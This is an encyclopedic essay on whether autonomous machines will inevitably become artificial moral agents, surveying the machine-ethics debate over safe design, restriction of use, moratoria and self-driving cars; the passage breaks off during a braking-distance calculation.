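# Whether machine autonomy is inevitable and whether complexity makes machines moral agents

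## What is meant by calling machine autonomy inevitable

Machine autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task in response to its surroundings without a person directing it as it works. A thermostat has a little autonomy, and a self-driving car has much more. Researchers in machine ethics, a field that took shape around a symposium in 2005, ask whether such machines should also be able to make moral judgements. Some of them, along with engineers and policymakers, believe machines will gain this ability whether or not we want them to. They reason that machines will act on their own where people can get hurt and will grow too complex for anyone to predict, so we will have to give them moral judgement. Critics answer that safe design, restricted use and human responsibility are enough, and that calling the outcome inevitable obscures the fact that someone is choosing it.

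The claim that machine autonomy is inevitable appears in arguments about self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, legal personhood for robots and the pace of AI development. Its meaning varies among these arguments, and so does the evidence that would count against it.

### Two meanings of autonomy

In computer science, "autonomy" has a modest meaning. *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan's defence of building machines with moral skills, adopts a definition on which a computer is autonomous if it follows a complex algorithm in response to its environment, with no human input at the time. A car that drives many routes and reacts to what it meets is autonomous in this sense. A robot that can only run one pre-programmed route is not, nor is one that a person steers by remote control. This technical autonomy comes in degrees.

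In philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government. In the tradition that goes back to Kant, an autonomous person acts on principles she accepts as her own, and for that reason can answer for what she does. A bedridden patient who does almost nothing unaided still exercises autonomy when she refuses a treatment, while a warehouse robot that works all night without supervision has none in this sense.

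Technical autonomy does not make a machine a moral agent, which is something whose actions we can judge right or wrong as its own and which, on most accounts, we can hold responsible. A car that drives without help is not therefore answerable for how it drives, though the two ideas are easy to confuse because both are called autonomy. Some of the people who build ethical machines agree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators reply separately to their critics. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, write that their machines make ethical decisions and act on them but lack the qualities that would make them responsible. They want the blame for a machine's bad behaviour to fall on its designers and builders.

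### Moor's four levels

The usual terms for degrees of machine morality come from *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* by the philosopher James Moor, who uses "robot" for software as well as hardware.

| Level | What puts something there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation helps or harms people, whether or not anyone intended that | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
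| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built safety or security into it | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical considerations and uses them to work out what to do | A disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first (hypothetical) |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will | Normal adult humans; no known machine |

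Most of the dispute concerns the line between implicit and explicit agents. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, distinguishes them by the rules they contain. A cash machine or a simple care robot follows instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The programmers derived those instructions from ethical principles such as honesty, but the program doesn't contain the principles. An explicit agent would also contain the principles, and would combine them with the facts to reach a decision nobody had written down in advance.

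Formosa and Ryan's crude example of the explicit kind is a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats maximising happiness as the right thing to do. They think someone could probably build a simple version already, but leave open whether anyone should. The example also shows how small the difference between kinds can be. An engineer could write nearly the same code as a rule for reducing casualties, with no mention of happiness or rightness, and the car would behave identically. In an earlier version of his scheme, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree". *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all.

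An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a machine that goes beyond built-in safety features by making moral judgements and acting on them without real-time human input. That puts it at the explicit level or above. Some writers draw the boundary elsewhere, which greatly affects whether a claim of inevitability is plausible. The roboticist Alan Winfield, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, says that implicitly ethical machines are inevitable and a good thing, but denies that explicit ones are inevitable. In 2019 he knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use, only a handful of laboratory prototypes. The claim that "ethical machines" are bound to come is therefore ambiguous unless it names a level, since it is a much safer prediction about cash machines than about machines that reason morally.

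### The argument step by step

Put together from several authors, the case for inevitability runs as follows.

1. Machines will work in places where people can come to harm.
2. They will act there without real-time human input.
3. As they grow more complex, nobody will be able to predict what they do.
4. It is safe to leave such machines alone only if they can reason morally.
5. Therefore moral machines will come.
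6. Therefore we should build them, or at least not oppose them.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins 2018), the paper to which both replies above respond, quotes much of this material. Both sides accept the first step of the argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that professional service robots are entering hospitals and armies, and they cite industry figures showing that 41,060 were sold in 2015, a quarter more than the year before. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz goes further and holds that any everyday decision can become morally charged once a machine's action or inaction might hurt somebody.

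The complexity argument is that programmers cannot foresee every situation a very complex system will meet in unpredictable surroundings, so the machine has to work out some of the right responses itself. Colin Allen and his co-authors conclude that such a system will need "ethical subroutines" of its own. (Another version holds that some software is already complex enough to count as a moral agent, which is a claim about what machines are rather than what they need.) Scheutz thinks morally competent robots are the only way to minimise harm to humans. Allen and Wendell Wallach call artificial moral agents (AMAs) "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", though later users of the argument tend to drop the qualification "in a weak sense".

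Two of the argument's inferences are weak. Unpredictability is a reason to worry about a machine, but it is an equally good reason to restrict what the machine can do, keep a person at the controls or give the job to someone else, and anyone who favours those measures denies the fourth step. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make a related point, that a machine can be present where moral decisions are made without making them. The fifth step also does not follow from the fourth. Even if only moral reasoners were safe to leave alone, moral machines would come only if people also insisted on safety and on automating the task. They might instead sell unsafe machines or not sell any.

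### Three senses of "inevitable"

In its unconditional sense, "inevitable" means that machine autonomy will happen whatever anyone does. Erica Neely comes closest to claiming this in Poulsen and colleagues. She places machines on a spectrum from toasters to true artificial intelligence, and argues that anyone who denies inevitability must believe that development will come to a hard stop somewhere along it. She finds that implausible because people seem to push the limits of knowledge and make things simply because they can. She thinks it is "essentially too late" to decide against general AI. Her evidence is a view of human nature, which supports a guess about the long run better than a forecast about any one product. She also limits her claim, saying that software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the operator probably never needs to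 be an artificial moral agent.

A conditional claim is weaker and easier to defend. Fabio Fossa, in the same collection, begins with the words "If we decide to automatize a task" and argues that if the task calls for moral agency when humans do it, handing it to an autonomous machine necessarily hands over a moral role as well. For cars, he says we can still forbid the technology, build cars with no moral sensitivity, or build cars with some. He prefers the last option, but the necessity starts only once somebody has chosen to automate. Rosas's claim has more conditions. AMAs become inevitable if AI learns to reason reliably about facts of every kind, if that AI goes into robots, and if the labour market needs those robots to move about freely.

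An outcome can also be inevitable by default, meaning that it will happen unless many actors coordinate to prevent it. Two carmakers might both prefer to wait until a system is better tested, but if each expects the other to launch early and take customers, both will launch early. Neither could prevent this alone, but a rule binding on both would change the result. Formosa and Ryan summarise the case for inevitability in terms of market forces, which is a claim of this type, and Fossa allows that it would be naïve to expect decisions about automation to rest on moral considerations alone. Testing such a claim requires knowing how many actors there are, whether they can check on one another, and what each would gain by not cooperating.

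### Technological determinism and its critics

The unconditional sense draws on an older idea, technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society as it does. Marx summed it up in the line "The hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord". The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a careful version in *Do Machines Make History?*. He believed that productive technology follows a single sequence, so no society reaches the steam-mill before the hand-mill or nuclear power before electricity. His evidence was that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology does not advance in sudden leaps, and that experts can predict its general direction decades ahead. He argued that accumulated knowledge and the skill of existing industry set the order. A steam engine, for example, needs someone who can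 cast large iron cylinders accurately. But he held that the sequence applies only to societies interested in developing such technology, and that rewards and policy influence its direction. Interchangeable parts did not catch on in France and England for lack of government interest or market demand, but succeeded in America with government support. Heilbroner called his position a "soft determinism" and tied the problem to a period in which the means of controlling technology were "still rudimentary". On that reading, technology seems inevitable largely because societies lack the coordination to control it.

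Historians and sociologists have objected more strongly. The slogan fits the historical record badly. MacKenzie, a sociologist, notes work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to extract dues. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, treated the idea of technology out of control as a subject for political thought, which shifted the discussion from the machines to the people who talk about them. The most detailed counter-example is the bicycle. Several designs were serious rivals in the 1880s, and Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, call the straight line later drawn from the high-wheeled "Ordinary" to the modern bicycle a "retrospective distortion". Some of the "safety ordinaries" that later accounts treat as curiosities sold commercially, while Lawson's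 Bicyclette, a key link in that line, was a commercial failure. Different groups also wanted different things from the high-wheeler. Some saw it as a macho machine, and designers gave them even larger front wheels; others saw it as dangerous, and designers lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back. The case shows that the winning design was not the only possible one. It does not show that the nineteenth century might have done without bicycles, so a determinist could accept all of it and still insist that autonomous machines of some kind were inevitable.

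### From forecast to advice

The first five steps of the argument are predictions, and the sixth, a claim about what we ought to do, does not follow from them alone. Formosa and Ryan, who defend AMAs, grant that the inevitability of an outcome "is not itself a reason in favour of it", and restate the point as a claim that we should not oppose AMAs, given that they are coming. Adam Poulsen, lead author of the collective reply, also rejects the idea that we should develop explicit or full ethical agents because they are inevitable. He defends them as useful where human carers are scarce.

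The restated claim is weaker, but it still needs the premise that opposition would be futile or do more harm than good. That premise has some plausibility if the outcome will happen whatever people do, though opposition might still delay the machines or keep them out of certain jobs. If the outcome depends on a decision to automate, opposing that decision is one way to avoid it. If it depends on a failure to coordinate, advising everyone not to bother helps bring it about. Advice to prepare is easier to defend, because preparing for an outcome need not cause it, as when a town prepares for a flood. Neely's wish to settle ethical questions before a technology is fully deployed is an example, and it would be sensible even if her prediction were wrong.

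Writers often combine forecast and advice in one sentence. In 2007 Moor wrote that as robots become more autonomous we will need to build more ethical considerations into them. In the version he published two years later, he added "like it or not" and wrote that robot ethics "simply cannot be avoided", which makes a recommendation sound like a statement of what must happen. His reason is the growing use of Predator drones and battle robots in places where there are civilians. That makes the ethics of such machines more urgent, but armies choose to deploy them and could choose otherwise. Pinch and Bijker's term "rhetorical closure" may fit here. It refers to a supposedly decisive argument that ends a public debate without convincing the specialists closest to the question. Whether talk of inevitability has affected policy in this way has to be judged case by case.

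Four questions help clarify claims that machine autonomy is inevitable. Does the speaker mean that machines will act unaided, that they will reason morally, or that rules about either will be needed? What condition does the prediction depend on, and has that condition been met? Who could choose otherwise, alone or with others? If the prediction is right, does it give anyone a reason to build the machine, prepare for it, restrict it, or do nothing?

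## The dispute over building moral machines

Most of the people who predicted moral machines were working on how to build them, and they hedged more than the best-known quotations suggest. Wendell Wallach, who wrote the book *Moral Machines* with the philosopher Colin Allen, made the prediction most flatly in 2007, writing that robots able to make moral decisions "will become a technological necessity". He is more tentative in the abstract of the same article, *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, where he describes engineers and scholars "anticipating practical necessities" by writing papers, attending workshops and starting a few experiments.

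A post on Wallach and Allen's blog, *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), opens by warning that it is "just a matter of time" before a decision by a computer or robot causes a human disaster, probably in circumstances its designers could not have predicted. Building moral reasoning into machines is only one possible response to that risk. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, written from the proponents' side, says that either engineers build moral decision-making into autonomous robots and software, or "we must stop" such machines, including weapons and service robots, from spreading into ever more activities. The author clearly expects engineers to build it, but leaves open the possibility of stopping the spread instead.

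In 2011, Allen and Wallach remarked that artificial moral agents (AMAs) are inevitable "in a weak sense". That December, Allen (2011) wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* that machines capable of following moral principles, let alone understanding them, still seemed remote. He was also sceptical of the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will suddenly overtake ours. These views were compatible with calling AMAs inevitable because he and Wallach had set a modest standard for them. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Machines*, a review of their book, explains that this standard was "functional morality", which requires a machine to monitor and adjust its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect, but does not require it to be conscious. They also admitted that it was early to be discussing AMAs.

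Matthias Scheutz applied the prediction most broadly. He holds that any everyday decision can become morally charged. On this view, a cleaning robot that drives past a collapsed man has made a morally significant choice, whatever its makers designed it for. In a passage that van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote, he asks for robots that resolve such situations in "human-like ways".

### Kettles, therapy dogs and Corti

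Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply first to Scheutz, asking how much autonomy a machine needs before his claim covers it and what he counts as harm. Industrial robots have injured and killed people, so his position implies that factories should turn them into moral agents too. Harm might also include what hackers and companies can do with personal data, since people have lost mortgages and been blackmailed and stalked that way. In that case, any appliance connected to the internet can do harm, so connected televisions, fridges and kettles all need moral reasoning. They call this conclusion "simply untenable".

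The argument about the kettle drops one of Scheutz's conditions. He was writing about an artificial agent that faces a choice, and a kettle that leaks data isn't choosing anything. The factory robot is a better counterexample, because some industrial robots respond to the people around them and engineers still protect workers with cages and cut-out switches. Few defenders of AMAs want to hold the broad claim anyway. Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to work safely. Ben Byford of the Machine Ethics Podcast, a contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, accepts that loss of data is a harm and suggests putting an AMA on the hub that connects the appliances. He gives no example of a moral decision the hub would have to make.

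The critics' next point is stronger. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people whom it could easily knock over. Its trainers make sure that it is safe and reliable, and nobody asks whether it reasons about ethics. The dog is in a morally charged situation but has no moral role, meaning that it isn't given moral decisions to make. Adam Poulsen replies that patients would be better off with a dog that understood their values, if we could have one, and that a care robot unable to see that an old person is lonely may do real damage. That is a reason to want a robot with such understanding, and he offers it as one. But he also writes that today's care robots are "delegated a moral role" just as the dog is, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that the dog has no such role. The two sides mean different things by the phrase, which causes problems throughout the exchange.

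The critics grant that robots will work in hospitals and armies, but they argue that anyone who predicts these robots will have moral roles must show that the roles are unavoidable too. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech that go with a heart attack. It shows its estimate to the operator, who decides what to do. Lives depend on the call, but a person makes the decision, and nothing forces the emergency service to hand it over to the software. Predicting instead that robots will be present without moral roles is correct but isn't very informative, because hospitals already contain machines without moral roles, such as microwaves and coffee machines.

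Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that the human in this arrangement "holds all of the responsibility" for the decision, which slightly oversimplifies the situation. The designers of such a system make a moral trade-off before any call comes in, when they set how strong the warning signs must be to raise an alarm. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer heart attacks, but more ambulances go to people who don't need them. An operator who has learned that the software is usually right may also stop questioning it. Keeping a person in charge therefore requires more than having one present, though none of this gives Corti a moral role in the critics' sense.

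Corti disproves the claim that every machine in a life-and-death setting will end up making moral decisions, but it cannot disprove the claim that some will. It is a working alternative for emergency calls, which is enough to show that handing over the decision there isn't inevitable. It provides no evidence about tasks where no operator could step in quickly enough, which are the tasks the defenders prefer to discuss.

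### What the defenders think is inevitable

Fabio Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues, denies that Corti is a counterexample. He argues that Corti's purpose is to get help quickly to someone having a heart attack, and that it isn't an autonomous machine because it cannot do this without a person. It would become an AMA only if engineers automated the whole emergency service, including the operators, and it would then have to behave in ways human operators found morally satisfactory. Fossa considers a compromise in which the machine freezes whenever a situation calls for moral judgement, but he thinks such a machine would lose its autonomy and much of its appeal.

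Fossa classifies Corti correctly, but this does not weaken the critics' argument. Their point was that an emergency service can adopt Corti and go no further. Fossa's claim assumes a decision to automate, which such a service has chosen not to make.

The automation of lifts poses a difficulty for Fossa's conditional claim that the moral role passes to the machine along with the task. Part of a lift attendant's job was to watch for trapped fingers and turn people away from a full lift, and an attendant who didn't bother would have deserved blame. Engineers automated the job with a door sensor and a weight limit, which left hardly any judgement in the task, and no lift reasons about ethics. Fossa could answer that the design of a lift still has a moral side, which the engineers dealt with. That is true, but then "moral role" means only that the machine's behaviour matters morally, which nobody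 disputes. Fossa himself says that a car with no moral sensitivity need not be unsafe.

In Poulsen and colleagues, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson object that critics have attributed to them a prediction they never made. They write that they foresaw an inevitable need for machine ethics, because engineers are developing machines that function on their own and whose actions matter ethically. They would keep people in the loop in some cases, such as where there is no agreement about what is right. Their claim about need is much weaker than the one under attack, since the need could go unmet, or ethicists could meet it by advising engineers, without any moral reasoning in the product.

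Poulsen similarly claims that the shortage of carers will make AMAs necessary in healthcare. The shortage is real, but its size depends partly on how much governments and employers pay carers and how many they train.

Erica Neely and Alejandro Rosas base their arguments on machines far more general than Corti. Neely argues that a general-purpose machine would meet moral situations mixed in with ordinary ones, as people do, and that having a human intervene every time would be impractical. Rosas adds that a machine able to learn about any subject would gain moral knowledge along with its general knowledge, because it would learn about social life, including what people owe each other and how they get hurt.

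Engineers can separate a machine's capability from its autonomy, but both arguments treat them as one. A system might know a great deal about every subject, including ethics, and still only advise, as Corti does. That is why Rosas also needs his condition about the labour market. Societies can also keep learning about a technology while forbidding some uses of it, so autonomy need not follow even if Neely is right to doubt that development will come to a hard stop. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys two decades later, but many countries forbid human cloning, and there is no confirmed case of a human clone. The pressure to clone people may, however, be weaker than the pressure to automate work.

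Byford thinks "the ship has already sailed". In share trading, drones and driverless cars, he writes, there is too much data and too little time for a person to make considered decisions. Speed is a good reason for an automatic response, but the response need not involve moral reasoning. For example, when prices fall too fast, stock exchanges halt trading under a rule written in advance, and the halt gives people time to think.

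The philosophers Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object to the whole line of argument. Even if AMAs existed, they write, it would not follow that we ought to use them or develop them further. Landmines and nuclear weapons exist, and no government has a duty to deploy them or invent better ones. They also point out that advocates were calling AMAs imminent in the mid-2000s and that none had appeared fifteen years later. That counts against anyone who expected AMAs soon, but hardly against Neely, who gave no dates. Their main point is that somebody must first decide to release a machine into a setting where it has to make moral choices. This objection applies to every version of the claim except one that ignores human decisions.

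### Whether safe design is enough

Proponents also argue that machines need moral reasoning so that they don't hurt us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have long handled dangerous machines in other ways. They design the danger out, by putting a guard over a lawn mower's blades or a sensor in a lift door, or they restrict where the machine is used, by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries, for example. The critics say machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the way to fix an unsafe product. They argue that if the only aim is to prevent harm, the machines should be called "safe", because calling them "moral" invites owners to believe that the machines care about them. They also want machine ethicists to state any further aim they have.

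The Andersons answer that ethics means doing the best thing available, which sometimes involves causing harm. For example, a robot looking after a small child might be right to push him over to stop him from running in front of a car. The example is fair, but a safety engineer can accommodate it without crediting the robot with moral reasoning. Seat belts, for instance, also bruise people in order to save their lives.

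Poulsen's example is an autonomous wheelchair. Its sensors stop it before it hits anyone, which is ordinary safe design. It can also let an impatient user take over the steering and speed, which he regards as an ethical decision in favour of the user's independence. If a collision is close, the chair locks the user out again. Two simple rules would produce the same behaviour, one giving the user control on request and the other taking it back when an obstacle is near. Poulsen also reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapts to users' values proved acceptable and usable. This suggests that people might like such robots, but it doesn't establish whether a robot has to reason about ethics to adapt in this way.

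Formosa and Ryan make the most careful case for building moral machines. They call the choice between safety and moral agency a false dichotomy and describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough: someone will come to harm unless the machine helps, one person's safety conflicts with another's, or safety conflicts with some other value. They add that a machine needs moral judgement in these situations only if handing the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

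A robot can be safe, in that it won't knock anyone into a river, and still fail to rescue someone who is drowning. Sison and Redín suggest that people avoid standing between the robot and the water, or that engineers build a separate rescue robot. The second suggestion is better because engineers can build rescue like any other function. An automated defibrillator, for example, checks a patient's heart rhythm and gives a shock only if the rhythm requires one. It saves lives without any representation of why lives matter. Rescue becomes morally difficult when the machine cannot reach everyone who needs saving.

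In Alan Winfield's laboratory experiments, a virtual guard robot tried to stop other characters from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Critics said that making the robot more capable would have helped, but making it more ethical would not. Formosa and Ryan reply that even a very capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone. Both points are correct, because better engineering makes these situations rarer but some will remain.

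Sometimes one person's safety conflicts with another's. Suppose that a robotic triage nurse has ten patients and enough medicine for six. Deciding who gets it takes a principle, such as treating the sickest first or those most likely to recover, which safe design alone cannot supply. Formosa and Ryan are therefore right that the situation calls for a moral choice, but a machine that applied a hospital's triage protocol would be carrying out a choice that people had already made. Rosas expects explicitly moral machines one day, but he recommends this approach for the dilemmas of self-driving cars. He thinks the law should settle what the cars do, and that they should most likely follow it without ethical reasoning of their own.

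Protocols do not settle every case, since two patients may tie, or one of the ten may be the only doctor who could treat the others. A machine that could weigh such facts would then do better than one that could only look up a rule. But a human nurse could weigh them too, and in most hospitals there is time to call one. Formosa and Ryan's argument therefore depends on their added condition, that reaching a person is impossible or inefficient. The condition is stronger when reaching a person is impossible, because the machine then needs some basis for acting. Where it is merely inefficient, that is a result of how many nurses the hospital has decided to employ. Sison and Redín say that we have no obligation to take people out of triage and could forbid it by law, as we forbid selling guns to minors. They ask what we would gain by delegating moral decisions to something that cannot take responsibility,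 however quickly it makes them.

If a patient refuses her medicine, a machine designed only for safety would keep pressing her to take it, although an adult is normally entitled to refuse. Formosa and Ryan point to EthEl, a system by the Andersons that weighs the possible harm against respect for the patient's autonomy, guided by experts' judgements. "Safe" is too narrow a word for what such a machine has to do. But a designer can also respect autonomy with a simple rule: the machine offers the dose, accepts a refusal and tells the nurse. This rule doesn't distinguish skipping a vitamin from skipping insulin, or a confused patient from a lucid one. The designer can add these distinctions one at a time or build a system that weighs them together. Which works better depends on how often each makes errors and disturbs the nurse, and nobody in this exchange presents evidence comparing the two.

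The critics van Wynsberghe and Robbins use an example about preventing misuse to show how hard it is to tell in advance which uses of a machine are wrong. A woman who has been drinking at home runs to her car to escape a violent partner, and the breathalyser won't let it start. Formosa and Ryan respond by asking whether a car that cannot consider her situation is really better than one that can. But the car would need information about her situation, and it has only a breath sample. An emergency override that leaves a record would help her more reliably than a car designed to judge whether she was telling the truth.

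The safety approach is still reasonably defensible after these examples, provided its supporters don't treat safety as the only value designers need to build in. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins never did, since they insist that ethics is more than preventing harm. But they do have to accept that a "safe" triage machine contains somebody's view of who should be treated first.

### The call for a moratorium

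Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by recommending to policymakers and academics a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". Research would continue, and the moratorium would protect the public while academics studied the problems. In their abstract, they write more broadly that the development of commercially available AMAs should not proceed until machine ethicists give good reasons for it.

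The narrower policy regulates what companies say about their products, and a regulator could enforce it by reading the advertisements. It follows naturally from the worry that the word "moral" misleads buyers. The broader ban regulates what is inside the product, so an inspector would have to tell an ethical principle from a casualty-reduction rule, even where the two make a car behave identically. It also needs a stronger argument than the one they give. They show that the reasons for building AMAs are weak, but people don't ordinarily need to prove that a product is necessary before they may sell it, and a government should be able to point to harm before it forbids one.

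Opponents of a ban argue on grounds of liberty that stopping informed adults from buying a machine that reasons about ethics, for their own good, is paternalism. If buyers might be misled, clear labelling is a milder remedy. Ignition locks can already trap someone in the breathalyser dilemma, and it is far from obvious that we should ban them. A commercial moratorium might also fail to cover armies, which could develop such machines largely outside the market. The critics' best answer is that they also want to protect "the indirect user" and society at large, since a pedestrian or a patient hasn't agreed to the risk. That answer is persuasive for cars and hospital robots, but much less so for a gadget that one person uses at home.

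Winfield sides with the critics on inevitability, but in Poulsen and colleagues (2019) he considered the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop explicit AMAs commercially. If they ever became practical, he wanted public consultation first and then stricter oversight than other robots get. Companies now sell chatbots that refuse some requests and give ethical reasons. It is debatable whether these programs use ethical considerations to decide or only produce text about them, and anyone drafting a moratorium on products that claim ethical reasoning would have to decide whether to include them.

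### How the definition decides the answer

The participants in this dispute agree more than their tone suggests. Almost all of them want safe machines, accept that robots will work among vulnerable people, and would keep a person in charge of at least some decisions. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on what each of them means by an artificial moral agent.

Sison and Redín call van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition of autonomous moral reasoning circular, because it defines the term as moral reasoning about a situation without live human input. They also object that it does little to explain "moral" beyond saying that the reasoning goes further than safety. Their own standard comes from Aristotle, who distinguished making something (*poiesis*), where the value lies in the product, from acting (*praxis*), where it lies in the action and the character of the person who acts. They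 argue that machines only make things, because an algorithm can select the means to a goal, but people have set the goal and the machine cannot depart from its instructions. They also hold that moral agency covers the whole of life, so skill in one domain, such as chess, is not enough.

By that standard, no existing machine comes close, and the claim of inevitability is false by definition. But we still face the practical question of whether a triage system should weigh patients' interests or look up a protocol, even if we agree to call neither kind of system a moral agent.

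The most recent review of the debate, *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025), goes to the other extreme. It opens with an earlier survey's definition of an AMA as a machine that behaves morally or at least avoids behaving immorally, which might include a lift that stops for a trapped hand.

| Account | What makes a machine an AMA | What becomes of inevitability |
|---|---|---|
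| Definition quoted by Reiter and colleagues | It behaves morally, or at least avoids immoral behaviour | True already, and not very interesting |
| Fossa, in Poulsen and colleagues | It fully automates a task that takes moral agency in a person | Follows once someone decides to automate such a task |
| Formosa and Ryan | It makes ethical judgements and acts on them in new situations without live human input | Gives way to a case for building some AMAs and not others |
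| Van Wynsberghe and Robbins | It reasons morally, without live human input, about more than safety | Unsupported, since machines can work without a moral role |
| Sison and Redín | It acts voluntarily and can choose its goals as well as the means | False of any machine that follows an algorithm |

Byford concludes that the dispute is semantic, because calling part of a machine a safety feature or an ethical one doesn't change how well the machine behaves. That is true for an engineer choosing between two programs with the same outputs. The label matters more to buyers, who may trust a "moral" robot more than they should, and to anyone trying to work out whom to blame.

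Reiter and colleagues examined ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only one, by Formosa and Ryan, openly argued for developing AMAs, while two argued against and seven took no side. A single reviewer selected the papers by following citations, so the count is weak evidence of opinion in the field. On inevitability, they write that AI must develop into AMAs to work well in morally complex settings, citing software that helps nurses with triage, software that advises judges, and driverless cars. They also report the objection that this is technological determinism and ignores regulation and public resistance. The triage and court systems support the critics, because they advise a person who makes the decision, as Corti does. The review ends by suggesting that AMAs "may be best suited as assistive ethical tools", but by van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition, a tool that only assists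 isn't an AMA. The suggestion is close to what opponents of moral machines originally recommended, though the review's loose definition of AMAs makes it sound like qualified support.

A conditional version of the inevitability claim does hold. Suppose that people fully automate a task, that it sometimes forces a choice between one person's interests and another's, that no rule written beforehand settles the choice, and that nobody can step in quickly enough. Then the machine will do something that we would have judged morally if a person had done it, and its makers would be wise to consider beforehand what it will do. Even so, they might do better to write another rule than to build a machine that reasons. These conditions rarely hold together in triage or in a care home, where someone can usually fetch a nurse. They seem most likely to hold on the road, where a car may have less than a second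 to respond.

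## Self-driving cars and the argument from unpredictability

The practical form of the complexity argument began with trains. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) started from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone steers it down a branch line, where it will kill one. Driverless trains were already common at airports, and several cities had begun to run them on their metros. Allen et al. called these trains "ethically oblivious" and suggested that such dilemmas would become more likely as rail networks grew more complex.

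They also explained why designers could not foresee every dilemma and program an answer to each. Hundreds of engineers in different companies build the parts of a modern machine, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to a new combination of inputs. A machine that does harm unknowingly is no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but that does little to protect the person it hurts. They concluded that a complex machine has to recognise the harm it might do and choose its actions accordingly.

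Allen and colleagues make two concessions that weaken any claim of necessity. They write that if there turn out to be clear limits on our ability to build or manage moral machines, we should turn to "more human intervention". They also say that moral competence would let companies deploy machines in places that might otherwise seem too risky. On that account, the need for moral competence comes partly from a wish to deploy the machines, and somebody could decide not to deploy them.

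Driverless metros have spread since 2006. Their engineers have dealt with the trolley problem mainly by keeping people off the tracks with tunnels, fences and often platform doors.

### Restricting the machine instead

Critics of moral machines recommend the same approach in general. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that the complexity argument assumes we should put complex robots where their unpredictability could hurt someone. Their counterexample is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers may not know which move it will make next, but it can only make moves in Go.

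They anticipate the reply that people are unpredictable too but are given moral roles anyway. They answer that most of us can assume a stranger won't deliberately harm us, and that society imprisons people who do serious harm. This answer does not help much with driving, where the danger is mostly carelessness. Driving licences and speed limits are a better comparison, because they restrict what people may do with a car before anyone gets hurt.

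Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, developed the idea of restriction into a method. In robotics, an "envelope" is the space a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi extended the term to the surroundings that people build around a machine so that it works. He gives the example of a dishwasher, where engineers put the washing inside a closed box because a humanoid robot would be bad at washing dishes at a sink. Robbins adds that the humanoid might mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and would have to share the kitchen with people.

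Robbins turns Floridi's description of when robots succeed into a test of when they are acceptable. Robbins says a machine passes only if we know five things about it: the data it learned from, the inputs it can receive, its function, its possible outputs, and the boundaries within which it works. We don't need to know how it reaches its decisions. Even if AlphaGo took in live security-camera footage from all over the world, its output would still be a harmless move in Go.

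### Why cars are the hardest case for the critics

A self-driving car fails this test badly because its inputs include whatever might happen on almost any road in any weather, and its outputs can kill. Robbins says a proper envelope would need signs and lane markings that send signals to the cars. Pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers would have to stay out, and the cars could not leave the zone. He worries that such a zone could be unjust, since people who couldn't afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads. He concludes that using a machine would be unethical where an envelope is too difficult to create, and gives driverless cars as his example. This is hard to reconcile with his later statement that he doesn't mean to rule out every machine with unlimited inputs, only that we must know when we are dealing with one.

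Formosa and Ryan argue against the stricter proposal, which would confine driverless cars to special zones. They say the cars could save many lives, so confining them would leave everyone outside the zones "at the mercy of more dangerous human drivers". The zones also would not remove every dilemma, because a car might break down in front of another, or a person or an animal might enter the zone. In an emergency there is no time to consult anyone. Ben Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, adds that the passenger is a poor backup, citing researchers who call it "overly optimistic" to expect people to stay alert during the ride.

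Formosa and Ryan go further and suggest that a machine might choose better than a person. A driver who must either swerve into a tree and die or carry on and kill a child will act on instinct. A computer could have time to weigh the moral considerations.

### How much time there is

Some arithmetic shows how far each side is right. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry, level road brakes at a steady 7 m/s², which is hard braking but within the reach of ordinary tyres. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 14 m. The car also keeps moving before the brakes come on. Assume an attentive person takes 1.5 seconds to react and a machine takes 0.2 seconds, though real times vary a good deal for both.

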